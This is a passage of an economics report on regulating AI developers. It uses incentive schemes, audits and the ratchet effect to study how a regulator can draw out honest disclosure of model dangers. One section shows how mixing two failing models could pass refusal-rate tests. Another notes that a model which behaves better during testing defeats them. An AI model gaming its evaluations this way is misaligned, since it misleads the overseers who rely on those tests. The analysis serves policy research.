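Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, used a menu of this kind, called the Information Quality Incentive, for the regional monopolies that operate the electricity and gas networks. Ofgem decided in advance how much each company could spend over several years, and a company that spent less kept part of the difference. Every company therefore had a reason to forecast higher costs than it expected.

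The CMA's *British Gas Trading Limited*, a 2015 ruling by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, explains how the incentive worked for local electricity networks. Ofgem made its own estimate of what an efficient company would spend and set this at 100. The company's forecast, compared with that estimate, then determined three things:

- the company's allowance, which gave Ofgem's estimate a weight of three quarters and the company's forecast a weight of one quarter;
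- the share of any saving or overspend that the company kept or bore, which fell as the forecast rose;
- an upfront reward, which shrank as the forecast rose and eventually became a penalty.

For a company that really expected to spend 100, the published figures were as follows.

| Forecast | Allowance | Share kept | Gain or loss against allowance | Upfront reward or penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
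| 90 | 97.5 | 65% | –1.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 110 | 102.5 | 55% | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 105 | 50% | 2.5 | –1.8 | 0.7 |
| 130 | 107.5 | 45% | 3.4 | –3.9 | –0.6 |

If the company forecast 120, its allowance was 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 120 = 105. It spent 100 and kept half of the 5 it had saved, but the upfront penalty took 1.8 of that 2.5, leaving 0.7. An honest forecast would have earned it 1.7. Without the upfront element, the company would have earned the most, of the forecasts in the table, by forecasting 130.

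An honest forecast was also the best choice for companies with other costs, even when it meant a loss. A company that expected to spend 120 lost 9.3 if it forecast 120, 10.3 if it forecast 100, and 9.6 if it forecast 130. A company that could do the job for 90 earned an information rent of almost 8 by forecasting 90.

### How the incentive fared

The five company groups under the incentive still forecast between 3.8% and 13.4% more than Ofgem estimated in its final decision of November 2014, and Ofgem allowed them £1.3 billion less than they had asked for. The gap does not prove that anyone lied, since Ofgem's estimates could have been too low. UK Power Networks, whose forecast was furthest above Ofgem's estimate, blamed much of its gap on information that arrived later and on Ofgem's judgments.

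Actual spending was more informative. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a presentation to the industry, reported that companies' forecasts had been "systematically higher" than what they were on course to spend, by as much as 23% in one group. Ofgem accepted that some of the difference could be real savings, but it also suspected inflated forecasts and decided to reassess the incentive.

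One likely reason for the failure is that inflating a forecast cost companies so little. In Ofgem's example from gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and then spent £85 million received only £0.3 million less than it would have with an accurate forecast. Accuracy paid the most, but a company might easily decide that a large safety margin was worth losing £0.3 million.

The companies could also influence Ofgem's estimate, which the calculation in the table treats as fixed. For local electricity networks, Ofgem based its benchmark partly on the companies' own submissions. Even a small influence would have reversed the incentive to forecast honestly. Under the terms for transmission networks, a company that expected to spend 110 gained only 0.12 more by forecasting 110 than by forecasting 120. If the higher forecast had raised Ofgem's estimate by just 1%, it would have been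 worth about 0.5 more to the company, making exaggeration profitable. A regulator of AI faces a similar risk if it judges each developer's report against standards that the developers helped to set.

Ofgem also changed the terms after the companies had filed their forecasts. It had announced that a company would get no extra reward if it forecast the same spending as Ofgem's estimate and then spent that amount. When late cuts to Ofgem's estimates left no company in line for an upfront reward, Ofgem raised the break-even forecast from 100% to 102.9% of its estimate, which was worth about £290 million to the companies. British Gas Trading, an energy supplier, appealed to the CMA, which accepted that some adjustment was reasonable but said that unexpected changes like this can affect the credibility of a regulator's later commitments. According to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*, the CMA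 partly upheld the appeal and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million.

Utility Week reported that Ofgem planned to drop the incentive from its next price controls. Under the planned replacement in electricity distribution, a company's share of savings would depend on how confident Ofgem was in its costs, and high-quality business plans would earn separate rewards (Oxera, 2020). Ofgem still seeks honest forecasts, and its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) has a chapter called "Truth Telling and Efficiency Incentives". But it also still cuts what companies ask for, and in its December 2025 decisions it allowed 85% of the baseline spending they requested, compared with 84% in the previous price controls (Oxera, 2025).

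Ofgem could compare every forecast with the outcome, because a network company's accounts eventually show what it spent. An AI regulator lacks this advantage, because a dangerous capability may never cause an accident, and if it does, the accident comes too late to be a useful check on the report.

### Fryer's two tracks

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer applies this branch of economics to AI in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (*The Wall Street Journal*, March 2026). He argues that lawmakers are writing rules for companies whose true costs and day-to-day behaviour they cannot see. He says he works with companies that have abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal risk, even though the algorithms produced more meritocratic results than human judgment alone.

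His alternative is to let companies choose between two regulatory tracks. On one, a company opens its records fully to a certified auditor and gets lighter duties in return. On the other, it keeps its records closed but accepts strict liability, meaning it pays for any harm it causes even if it was not careless. The penalties match the harm to society. Full transparency should be little burden for a safe company but disastrous for one that is hiding something, so the risky company should choose liability. The regulator then learns about a company's risk from its choice.

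In the running example, a dangerous developer on the liability track faces expected damages of 30, so it would rather take its own precautions at a cost of 10. It will stay off the transparent track only if the expected penalty from an audit there is at least 10. With a maximum penalty of 50, the auditor must find the danger with probability at least 0.2, which is the same condition as before. The menu still requires good audits, but an auditor with full access should reach that probability more easily.

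Liability works badly for rare disasters. An expected harm of 30 could mean a 1% chance of a harm of 3,000. If the developer can pay only 50 before it goes bankrupt, its expected liability is 0.5, and it has little reason to take precautions that cost 10. A safe developer might also choose the liability track, to avoid showing its trade secrets to an auditor, and then the regulator would learn nothing from the choice. The sorting also fails if developers don't know how risky they are, which may be true of a start-up still learning what its system can do.

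### Licences that depend on test results

Singh and colleagues study a menu whose payoff depends on tests, so the regulator does not have to wait for harm. It works in four steps.

1. The regulator sets a requirement for models, an entry fee and a cap on what a licence can be worth.
2. It publishes a menu of licences. Each one specifies how much a provider may charge for its service after each possible test result.
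3. The provider, which knows how its model tends to behave, decides whether to pay the fee and which licence to take.
4. The regulator observes the test results, and these determine what the licence is worth.

To keep providers whose models fail the requirement out of the market, the menu must not include any licence from which they can expect to get back more than their fee. It must also include at least one licence from which a provider whose model meets the requirement can expect to earn more than the fee.

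The simplest licence is worth the full cap if the model passes a test and nothing if it fails. Because a test uses a limited sample, a bad model will sometimes pass by luck. The provider of a bad model won't apply only if the chance of a lucky pass is no greater than the fee divided by the cap. In one of the paper's experiments the fee was 15 and the cap 250, which would allow a 6% chance. The 5% chance of error that statisticians often accept would therefore be low enough. But if the licence were worth 1,000, a 5% chance of passing would be worth 50, so a provider would pay the fee of 15 to submit a bad model, and might submit several. A regulator of a very profitable market therefore needs stricter tests or higher fees.

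### When no menu can work

For some requirements, no menu can keep out every non-compliant provider and retain every compliant one. Each model has a probability distribution over possible test results. Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can do both if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. The set is convex if every random mixture of distributions in it also belongs to it. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so that a distribution is also non-compliant if non-compliant ones can come arbitrarily close to it.

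To see why convexity matters, suppose a rule requires a model to refuse more than 85% of requests for help with pathogens and more than 85% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Model A refuses 99% of the pathogen requests but only 75% of the cyberattack requests. For model B, the figures are reversed. Both models fail. A provider could use a coin toss to decide whether each request goes to A or B. The combined service would refuse 87% of both kinds of request and pass, although the provider has improved neither model.

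The regulator cannot fix this by rewriting the licences. A licence's average value to the combined service is halfway between its value with A alone and its value with B alone. So if the licence is worth more than the fee to the combined service, it is also worth more than the fee with at least one of the two failing models, and a provider with that model would enter the market too. The regulator could remove every licence with this defect, but that would also exclude an honest provider whose single model refuses 87% of both kinds of request, because that model produces the same test evidence as the combined service.

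This argument shows that the failing set must be convex. It must also be closed, because if a licence is worth no more than the fee under each of a sequence of failing models, it is worth no more than the fee under the model they approach. Conversely, if the failing set is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from any compliant distribution, and that boundary defines a licence that is worth more than the fee only on the compliant side.

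The example fails because it has two requirements. A model fails a checklist if it fails any item, so the checklist's failing set is the union of the items' failing sets. Each of these may be convex, but their union usually isn't. This is a practical problem because a regulator of advanced AI would naturally want separate limits for biological, cyber and other dangers.

Singh and colleagues demonstrate the loophole in a simulation. They prohibited three distributions over three possible results. Each distribution gave a different result a probability of 30% and the other two 35%. A provider mixed the three distributions equally, so that each result came up a third of the time. When the regulator compared this evidence with each prohibited distribution separately, it found no match and granted a licence. When the regulator also prohibited every mixture of the three, the provider did not participate.

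Prohibiting mixtures makes a rule enforceable, but it also excludes some compliant providers, including the honest one in the refusal example. The paper's other solution is to replace the checklist with a weighted average. If the rule required an average refusal rate above 90%, A, B and their mixture would all fail with 87%. But a model that refused 99% of pathogen requests and 82% of cyberattack requests would pass with 90.5%. Averaging is a poor choice when either danger could be catastrophic, because refusing to help with a pathogen does nothing to stop a cyberattack. In that case, excluding a few acceptable services is probably better. A regulator with access to the provider's systems could also test A and B separately, but the theorem applies to regulators that can only observe the service from outside.

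The paper's other experiments used bird photographs and simulated data on fairness, not dangerous capabilities. In the bird test, the regulator wanted to exclude a model that often classified birds by the background. The provider of that model could not recover its fee of 15, while the licence of a model that relied less on the background rose to the cap of 250.

All these results assume that providers are rational and care about their expected earnings. The menu does not physically stop anyone from releasing a model, so a company that is overconfident or desperate to beat a rival may pay the fee and take the risk. The results also assume that the provider knows how its model is likely to perform and that the tests resemble real use, which they do not if the model behaves better during tests. Because a licence controls only what a provider can earn from selling a service, it does little to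 deter a company that wants a dangerous model for internal use.

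## When today's report sets tomorrow's treatment

Once a developer admits to a lasting danger, a regulator can act on that admission in every later round. Terms that would make honesty worthwhile in a single round may therefore be far too weak when reporting is repeated. Economists first studied this problem, called the ratchet effect, in factories.

### Factories that held back

Central planners seldom knew how much a factory could produce, so they based its next target partly on its last result. A factory that beat its target got a higher one. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. A manager had to weigh the reward for a good year against the harder targets that would follow, and could do better by producing less than the factory could.

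Workers in market economies did the same. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2010) quotes a worker at a large tire plant from a 1931 study. When the pieceworkers in one department pushed their earnings up to $12 a day, the company cut the rate. After that they knew $7 was the most the company would pay, and they took care not to do more than $7 worth of work.

An AI developer can be in almost the same position as the factory. If it shows that it can test a model thoroughly in two weeks, the regulator may demand the same tests in the same time for every later model. More often, the developer would want to hide a danger in its model rather than its ability to test quickly, but in both cases the regulator uses what it has learned to set worse terms for the developer.

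### Honesty over two rounds

Weitzman assumed that the planner committed in advance to a way of revising targets. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) dropped that assumption because planners in practice usually made no such commitment. The paper, published in a journal in 1985, became the standard starting point for the theory.

In their model, a factory is either productive or unproductive, and only the factory knows which. The planner offers it a fixed sum plus a bonus for each unit of output. After seeing the first period's output, the planner sets new terms for the second and last period.

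In the second period, a planner that knows a factory is productive pays it just enough to keep it running. If the planner is unsure, it has to offer terms that an unproductive factory could accept, which give a productive one more than it needs to keep running. This excess, called an information rent, grows as the planner becomes more convinced that the factory is unproductive. A productive factory that produces its natural output in the first period reveals that it is productive and loses the rent in the second.

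The factory therefore compares the first-period profit it gives up by holding back with the later rent it protects. If holding back costs more than the largest possible rent, it reveals itself. If holding back costs less than the rent it would get from a planner that had learned nothing, it always hides. Between these limits it hides only some of the time. When some productive factories reveal themselves, low output becomes a more convincing sign of low productivity, so those that still hide earn a larger rent. In equilibrium, just enough of them reveal themselves to make hiding and revealing equally profitable.

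Suppose the running example lasts two rounds. The developer reports once, at the start, and the only audit comes at the end of the first round. Half-strict treatment, which made an admission cost 5 and was enough to get the truth in a single round, now fails. The regulator still knows about the danger in the second round, and full strictness is then its best policy. The two choices cost the dangerous developer:

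- admission: 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14
- lie: 0.1 × (50 + 0.9 × 10) = 5.9

The lie is cheap because nine times out of ten the audit misses it, and the developer gets light treatment in both rounds.

A regulator that cannot promise light treatment in the second round must provide the whole incentive for honesty in the first. An honest developer will lose 9 in the second round, so it must gain 3.1 in the first to bring its total loss down to 5.9. Light treatment in the first round is not enough, because it only reduces that round's loss to zero. If the regulator treats the developer strictly in the first round, it must also pay the developer 13.1, compared with 5 when there is only one round.

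A payment that large gives some companies a reason to claim that a safe model is dangerous. A company that plans to retire its safe model after one round could make this claim, lose 10 from strict treatment, collect 13.1 and withdraw the model before the second round, ending up 3.1 ahead. Economists call this strategy "take the money and run". The regulator would be paying for false confessions and restricting safe models, and it could no longer infer from an admission that a model was dangerous.

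The regulator could deter such companies by spreading the payment over several rounds, as in the contracts *Turning the Ratchet* describes. But a developer that really is dangerous must then trust the regulator to keep paying after getting the information it wanted.

The planner in Freixas and colleagues' model can also make a factory lose more by hiding its productivity. If a higher bonus does this, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as the best bonus for a single period. In some cases, the planner does best with first-period terms so harsh that an unproductive factory shuts down, because a productive factory gains less by imitating one that produces nothing. The equivalent for AI is a burden on every developer that claims to be safe, and in the one-round example that burden outweighed its benefits.

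In 1988, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole applied the argument to regulated companies, and Oliver Hart and Tirole applied it to an owner who repeatedly rents something to a customer without knowing how much the customer values it. *Turning the Ratchet* summarizes a 2020 paper by Gerardi and Maestri in which the relationship never ends. When both sides are very patient, the productive type imitates the unproductive type unless unproductive types are rare. Safe AI developers correspond to the unproductive type, since they are the ones worth imitating. The result suggests that where most developers are safe, the regulator may learn very little from reports, however long it waits.

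Information can also come out gradually, with a few of the agents who are still concealing it coming forward each round. *Turning the Ratchet* finds this pattern when one principal deals with many agents who can all see whether it keeps its promises. A later section discusses this visibility as a remedy.

### Reporting once or every round

The running example can also have infinitely many rounds. Suppose first that the developer reports only once, and the regulator audits that report at the end of the first round. If the regulator finds a lie, it fines the developer and treats it strictly in every later round. Otherwise, it continues to believe the developer.

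An honest developer gets strict treatment in every round. Since each round counts for 0.9 times the one before, its total loss is:

10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100

A developer that lies loses nothing in the first round. With probability 0.1 the audit then catches it, and it pays the fine *F* and faces strict treatment from the second round on, which costs 0.9 × 100 = 90. Honesty is its best choice if:

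0.1 × (*F* + 90) ≥ 100, so *F* ≥ 910

The necessary fine was 100 in a single round. It is now 910 because one successful lie gets the developer light treatment permanently, while the developer risks being caught only once.

Now suppose that the developer must renew its report every round and that the regulator audits every report. Call the expected cost of lying until caught *L*. In the first round, the liar again faces an expected cost of 0.1 × (*F* + 90). With probability 0.9 it escapes and is in the same position one round later, which is worth 0.9 × *L* today. So:

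*L* = 0.1 × (*F* + 90) + 0.9 × 0.9 × *L*

*L* = (0.1 × *F* + 9) ÷ 0.19

Honesty is best if *L* is at least 100. That requires 0.1 × *F* + 9 ≥ 19, so *F* ≥ 100, the same threshold as in a single round. With renewal, each lie gains the developer only one more round of light treatment, worth 10, so an expected fine of 10 is enough to deter it.

Honesty is no less costly to the developer under renewal than in a single round. With fines legally capped at 50 and an audit probability of 0.1, lying until caught costs 14 ÷ 0.19 = 73.7. This is still less than 100, so the dangerous developer lies. But the regulator can again solve this by doubling the audit probability to 0.2. If the developer reported only once, an audit would need to catch a lie 71% of the time.

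| Arrangement | Fine needed if audits catch 10% of lies | Audit probability needed if the fine is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 100 | 0.20 |
| Two rounds, one report and audit | 181 | 0.32 |
| Endless rounds, one report and audit | 910 | 0.71 |
| Endless rounds, new report and independent audit each round | 100 | 0.20 |
| Endless rounds, new reports but audits with the same blind spot | 910 | 0.71 |

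The last row shows how much depends on the audits being independent, so that each has a fresh chance of finding the lie whatever the earlier ones missed. If auditors use the same tests every time, a developer whose lie goes undetected in the first audit knows it will go undetected in the rest, so a hundred such audits deter no better than one. A regulator that relies on renewal should change the auditors, the tests or the records they examine from round to round. It also has to pay for all these audits.

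The fine of 910 depends on the danger lasting. If there were an even chance after each round that the developer would retire the model, ending the restriction, the fine needed for a single report would be only about 174, while the fine with renewal would still be 100. Renewal therefore matters most for lasting facts, such as a capability that successor models inherit or a habit of careless testing.

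A renewed report has to make the developer state the same fact again, and California's quarterly summaries may not require that. Renewal can also give a developer that has lied a reason to keep lying. Because the danger is lasting, admitting it in the third round shows that the first two reports were false, and the regulator may fine the developer for both.

Like the one-round calculation, these analyses assume that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* considers cases in which both sides are still learning, as when a factory installs new equipment and neither managers nor workers know what output to expect. Adjusting the standard as results come in is efficient, but it weakens the incentive to produce good results. The prospect of stricter treatment in later rounds could also discourage a developer from testing its model, as heavy fines can.

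### What a binding promise would change

Freixas and colleagues point out that a planner never does worse by being able to commit, because it can always commit to what it would have done anyway. For a private fact that never changes, the best binding policy can be to find the best terms for one round and repeat them. Banchio and Yang (2021), in *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment*, trace this result to Nancy Stokey's 1979 analysis of a seller's prices. If the fact changes over time, a committed planner can do better by adjusting its terms, a case David Baron and David Besanko studied in 1984.

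In the running example, a committed regulator could repeat the half-strict terms in every round and audit every claim of safety. Its expected loss would stay at 4 a round.

Audits let the regulator do slightly better because they provide evidence that Stokey's seller lacks. The regulator could promise that a developer caught lying would never get the milder terms. A developer that lies until caught loses 73.7, so an honest one could then lose up to 7.37 a round and still have no reason to lie. The regulator could make its treatment of an honest dangerous developer about three-quarters strict, and its expected loss would fall to just over 3.

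The regulator will later want to break this promise. The seller in Banchio and Yang's model has the same problem. It wants to promise a lower price tomorrow to a customer who buys today, but the purchase suggests that the customer values the product highly, so tomorrow the seller will want to charge more. The customer expects this and may refuse to buy today. Banchio and Yang show that, under their assumptions, a seller that cannot commit earns no more by reacting to purchases than by posting all its prices in advance. By analogy, a regulator that cannot commit might do just as well with a fixed schedule of treatment that ignores reports, although their proof covers only prices.

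Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners do not commit themselves. A planner may be free to change the terms, and a successor may feel no duty to honor them. Long-term plans take a lot of work to design when there are many factories. New information may also arrive, and a binding plan would have to state in advance how the planner would respond to every possibility. An AI regulator faces all these obstacles. It can hardly promise in 2026 how it will treat a model with abilities nobody has yet imagined, and its promise might not bind a new government or another agency.

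The revelation principle no longer holds in its usual form when the regulator cannot commit to how it will use a developer's answers. A developer that answers a direct question truthfully reveals everything, and the regulator will act on everything it knows. Some procedures work only because they leave the regulator partly ignorant, so a direct question with a truthful answer cannot reproduce them.

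*Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (Doval and Skreta, 2020) describes two ways to repair the principle. Helmut Bester and Roland Strausz (2001) developed the earlier one, for procedures in which the regulator sees exactly what the other side reports. The regulator can still get the best results by asking directly about the private fact, but the theory can no longer assume that everyone answers truthfully. Under the best arrangement, some people may lie some of the time.

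Doval and Skreta restore truthful answers by placing a device between the two sides. The developer reports to the device in confidence. The device then publishes a signal, which determines both the treatment in that round and what the regulator believes about the developer afterwards. Doval and Skreta prove that this type of procedure can reproduce the outcome of any other procedure available to a regulator that can commit itself for one round at a time. The procedure must satisfy three main conditions:

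- the developer must be willing to take part and tell the device the truth;
- the regulator's beliefs must follow correctly from the signals;
- the regulator's later choices must be the ones it would want to make, given those beliefs.

In the two-round example with a go-between, the go-between asks the developer whether its model is dangerous. It then shows the regulator a red light for a quarter of dangerous developers, chosen at random, and a green light for everyone else. A red light proves that the model is dangerous, so the regulator is strict in both rounds. After a green light, the probability of danger is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. Strict treatment becomes worthwhile only at one-third, so the regulator is content with light treatment.

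A dangerous developer that tells the go-between the truth has a 25% chance of strict treatment in both rounds, in which case it loses 19. Otherwise it gets a green light, followed by a 10% chance that the audit reveals the danger and it loses 9. Its expected loss is 0.25 × 19 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 9 ≈ 5.4. Lying would raise that to 5.9, so it tells the truth. If the regulator asked directly, an honest dangerous developer would lose 19, so every dangerous developer would lie. Using the go-between lowers the regulator's expected loss in the first round from 6 to 5.

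The gain is small, and three out of four dangerous developers still get light treatment in the first round. The arrangement also requires a go-between that can keep a secret from the regulator, and that secrecy would be hard to defend after an accident. Still, it shows that a regulator that cannot stop itself from using what it is told may learn more if it arranges in advance to receive less information. A regulator might instead try promising to use only part of a disclosure, which the next section examines.

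### Experiments with managers and students

The ratchet effect is hard to detect in business records because they don't show what people could have done. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets each participant's ability.

Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran an experiment with Chinese students and with Chinese managers who had dealt with planners in their own work. One participant, playing a firm, knew the firm's productivity and chose its output. Another, playing the planner, saw the output and set an easy or a tough contract. Fréchette (2014), in *Experimental Economics Across Subject Populations*, reports 10 sessions with students and 12 with managers from the textile industry. Everyone played 36 games, switching roles after every six.

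Some participants played for high stakes. In the standard version, a firm that hid its productivity could expect about 30 yuan a game. The managers and some of the students played for five times as much, about 150 yuan a game, which was an eighth of an associate professor's monthly wage.

At first, most productive firms chose the output that was best in the short term, which revealed their productivity. Planners offered easier contracts to firms with low output, and with experience more of the productive firms learned to hide their productivity. But a sizeable share were still not hiding it in the last 12 games. Higher pay made students hide more at the start but made no difference by the end. Describing the game in terms of planners, firms and contracts, rather than in abstract language, led managers to hide more but had little effect on students playing firms.

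A 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri found little sign of the effect. Most of the productive participants revealed that they were productive in the first of two periods, and the other side often failed to take advantage of this. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game may have been too complex and abstract for people to learn from it.

Their own experiment, in France, was much simpler. Participants played workers who rented a food stand or firms that owned one. The baseline version had 42 firms and 14 talented workers, and a computer played the untalented ones. In the first stage, a talented worker earned 35 from high output or 22.5 from low output. The firm saw the output but not the talent, then charged a low or a high rent for a second stage that was twice as long. There, a talented worker could earn 70 at the low rent but only 34 at the high one. Hiding talent behind low output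 therefore cost the worker 12.5 in the first stage and could gain 36 in the second.

Talented workers chose low output in 3 of 70 cases (4%) when the game had one stage, and in 171 of 280 (61%) when it had two. Firms charged the high rent after 92% of high outputs but only 12% of low ones, so a talented worker could expect about 88 in total from hiding and 72 from high output. Even so, four of the 14 chose high output every time. Hiding almost disappeared when Charness and colleagues introduced competition, which bears on a remedy discussed later.

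Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Charness and colleagues cite a 1999 study of farm leases by Allen and Lueck that found only limited evidence of the ratchet effect. *The Ratchet Effect* uses annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 to study how organizations set targets. Targets rose after good performance, but managers who had done well found their next targets easier. The paper therefore rejects the ratchet effect in its data. A higher target doesn't hurt a manager who has become better at the job, and the same could be true of a developer whose safeguards improve faster than the regulator's demands increase.

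None of these studies tested AI developers, so any conclusion about developers is an inference. Using students instead of professionals is probably not the main weakness. Fréchette reviewed 13 studies that compared the two groups and found that in nine, professionals responded much as students did. Where the groups differed, professionals were more often further from the theory, partly because they brought habits from their work into the laboratory.

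The differences between a participant and a company matter more. An AI company has lawyers, time to think and far more money at stake, so it should be quicker than a student to see the advantage of hiding. But the participants hid by producing less, which didn't require them to sign a false statement, risk a fine or rely on colleagues to keep quiet. The experiments therefore seem closer to a developer holding back on testing than to one lying about its results. They also paired participants with new partners for each game, whereas a developer faces the same few regulators for years.

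Researchers could test for the effect in AI by checking whether developers' filings become less informative after a regulator acts on one. The enforcement cases in California and Europe are still too few and too recent for this test.

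## Choosing how far to act on what is disclosed

When a developer admits to a danger, the regulator's best immediate decision is to act fully on the admission. But developers that expect this will not disclose the next one. A regulator that never acted on admissions could hear about every danger and be no better off. The best policy usually lies between these extremes.

### How strict to be after an admission

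In the running example, let a developer that admits to a danger get a fraction *x* of strict treatment. The regulator might restrict only some uses of the model, or restrict the whole model for part of the round. The developer then loses 10*x*, and the public still suffers harm of 30 × (1 − *x*). A lie still costs it 5 on average, so it tells the truth if:

10*x* ≤ 5, so *x* ≤ 0.5

As long as developers tell the truth, the regulator's expected loss is:

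0.2 × (10*x* + 30 × (1 − *x*)) = 6 − 4*x*

More strictness therefore reduces the loss until *x* reaches 0.5, where the loss is 4. Beyond that point the dangerous developer lies and gets light treatment, and the loss jumps back to 6.

| Strictness after an admission (*x*) | Cost of admitting | Dangerous developer's best choice | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Truth | 6 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | Truth | 5 |
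| 0.5 | 5 | Truth | 4 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | Lie | 6 |
| 1 | 10 | Lie | 6 |

The regulator loses 6 if it ignores admissions, because it knows which developers are dangerous but does nothing about it. It also loses 6 if it acts on admissions fully, because then no developer admits anything. The smallest loss it can achieve is 4, halfway between the loss of 6 without information and the loss of 2 with full information.

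Because the loss jumps once *x* passes the limit, a regulator that is unsure where the limit lies should err on the side of leniency. For example, it may not know whether developers expect audits to catch 6% of lies or 10%. At 6%, the expected penalty for a lie is only 3, so *x* can be no higher than 0.3. If the two cases are equally likely and the regulator sets *x* at 0.3, developers tell the truth in both and the loss is 4.8. If it sets *x* at 0.5, they tell the truth only in the 10% case, and the average loss is 5.

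Better enforcement against lying lets the regulator act more fully on what developers disclose. If the cap on fines rose from 50 to 75, *x* could rise to 0.75 and the loss would fall to 3.

Other costs of admitting a danger have the opposite effect. Suppose an admission also exposes the developer to a lawsuit with an expected cost of 3. The developer will accept a total cost of 5, which leaves only 2 for the restriction. The highest possible *x* falls to 0.2, and the regulator's loss rises to 5.2. The restriction would have prevented harm, whereas the lawsuit transfers money. This is a reason to protect developers from lawsuits based on their own admissions, but not a conclusive one. Victims would lose compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit may discourage companies from building dangerous models, which the example ignores because it takes the danger as given.

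### Going back on the promise

Once the regulator knows that a developer is dangerous, it has reason to switch from half-strict to fully strict treatment. Switching would cut its loss from 20 to 10 a round, and officials would find it hard to explain to the public why they had left a known danger half restricted. A developer that foresees the switch conceals the danger, and the regulator's expected loss is then 6 instead of 4.

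A regulator that has promised restraint may keep its promise because it wants future disclosures, especially if other developers are watching. But if there is only one developer, and it has revealed a single fact that will not change, the regulator has nothing more to learn about that fact and loses nothing by breaking the promise. Legislators can try to prevent this by limiting how the regulator may use disclosures, by having reports go to a separate body, or by delaying the regulator's response.

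A limit on use does the least damage if it rules out lawsuits and penalties over the admitted fact but still allows safety restrictions up to a stated level. Barring only the report itself from court would not be enough, because an official who had read it could demand the same facts through an inspection or a subpoena. A serious limit would therefore have to cover evidence that officials found with the report's help, though they could often claim that they would have found it anyway. Developers could also abuse a broad limit. A company that expected an investigation could rush to report everything so that investigators could not use it against the company. The protection should therefore cover only facts that the regulator did not already have.

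Legislators could instead have one body receive reports and another restrict models. The receiving body would pass on only what the law allowed, such as general patterns or a warning about dangers above some threshold. This resembles the go-between that Doval and Skreta proposed. California already has separate bodies for receiving reports and enforcing the law, but SB 53 lets incident reports pass between them. If the two were truly separate, nobody with the power to act would know everything the developer had disclosed, which would look like negligence after an accident.

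A delay is easier to write into law than half-strict treatment, because anyone can check a date. If the danger is lasting and every round brings a new report and an independent audit, a developer facing immediate strict treatment loses 100 by being honest and 73.7 by lying until caught. If strict treatment starts three rounds after an admission, the honest developer loses only 0.9³ × 100 = 72.9, so telling the truth becomes its best choice. The regulator's loss averages about 3.1 a round, almost the same as if it had promised to be three-quarters strict permanently. But with rounds of 90 days, the regulator would have to leave a model it knew to be dangerous under light treatment for about nine months, and it would be very strongly tempted to act sooner.

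### Dangers too large for a promise

Suppose the regulator has promised half-strict treatment and a developer then admits to a danger with an expected harm of 300 a round instead of 30. Keeping the promise leads to a loss of 5 + 150 = 155 in one round, while full strictness leads to a loss of 10, so breaking the promise once would save 145. Honest reports about ordinary dangers are worth only 20 over all future rounds, because they reduce the expected loss from 6 to 4 a round. A sensible regulator would therefore break the promise, and sensible developers would not expect it to do otherwise.

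The regulator should therefore exclude extreme dangers from the promise in advance. It must then be more lenient about other admissions, even if developers cannot tell which admissions it will treat as extreme. If one admission in ten leads to full strictness, the regulator can be at most 44% strict with the other nine, because the average must stay at 50%. A vague exclusion would lower that limit further, since developers would fear that it covered them. Wording like California's proposed test for emergency shutdowns, which requires compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, could keep the exclusion narrow.

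A developer that knows its AI poses an extreme danger will conceal that danger. Promises of leniency are therefore least useful for the dangers a regulator most needs to know about.

For those dangers, the regulator can get the truth by being harsher with developers that claim to be safe. Suppose it is fully strict with developers that admit a danger and half-strict with everyone else. Lying then saves a dangerous developer only 5, which is no more than the expected fine, so it admits the danger. The regulator's expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6, whatever the size of the possible harm. Strict treatment for all leads to a loss of 10. Half-strict treatment of admitted dangers alone leads to a loss of 31 if the possible harm is 300, and it is worse than this policy whenever the harm exceeds 50.

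The regulator must also commit to this arrangement, but now it will be tempted to relax the restriction. Once only safe developers claim to be safe, restricting them looks pointless. But if the regulator lifts the restriction, dangerous developers will claim to be safe too. A fixed rule for every new model, such as a period of restricted release, would help the regulator resist this temptation.

### Learning from a buyer who plans ahead

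Computer scientists have worked out how much one side can learn when the other knows that its answers will be used against it. Their main examples come from online advertising. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who repeatedly offers advertising space to the same buyer. In each round the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. Only the buyer knows what the space is worth to it.

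Sellers can use standard learning programs that adjust the price based on past sales. These programs aim for low *regret*, which normally means the revenue missed compared with the best fixed price in hindsight. A clever buyer can defeat such a program by refusing everything except very low prices. The program then settles on a very low price with regret close to zero, because that price was the best one given the buyer's refusals. A program that is better at reducing this kind of regret lowers its price sooner.

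Amin and colleagues therefore defined *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what an honest buyer would have paid:

strategic regret = *T* × *p*\* × (probability that the buyer's value is at least *p*\*) − the seller's expected revenue

Here *T* is the number of rounds and *p*\* is the best fixed price for a seller who knows how the buyer's value varies. The seller's revenue is what it earns from a buyer who knows the pricing method and responds to maximize its own gain. A method has "no regret" if the average regret per round approaches zero as *T* grows.

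Whether this is possible depends on the buyer's patience. If the buyer gives each round γ times the weight of the one before, its *horizon*, written *T*γ, is the sum of these weights. Over many rounds, the sum is close to 1 ÷ (1 − γ). The developer in the running example, with γ = 0.9, has a horizon of 10 rounds.

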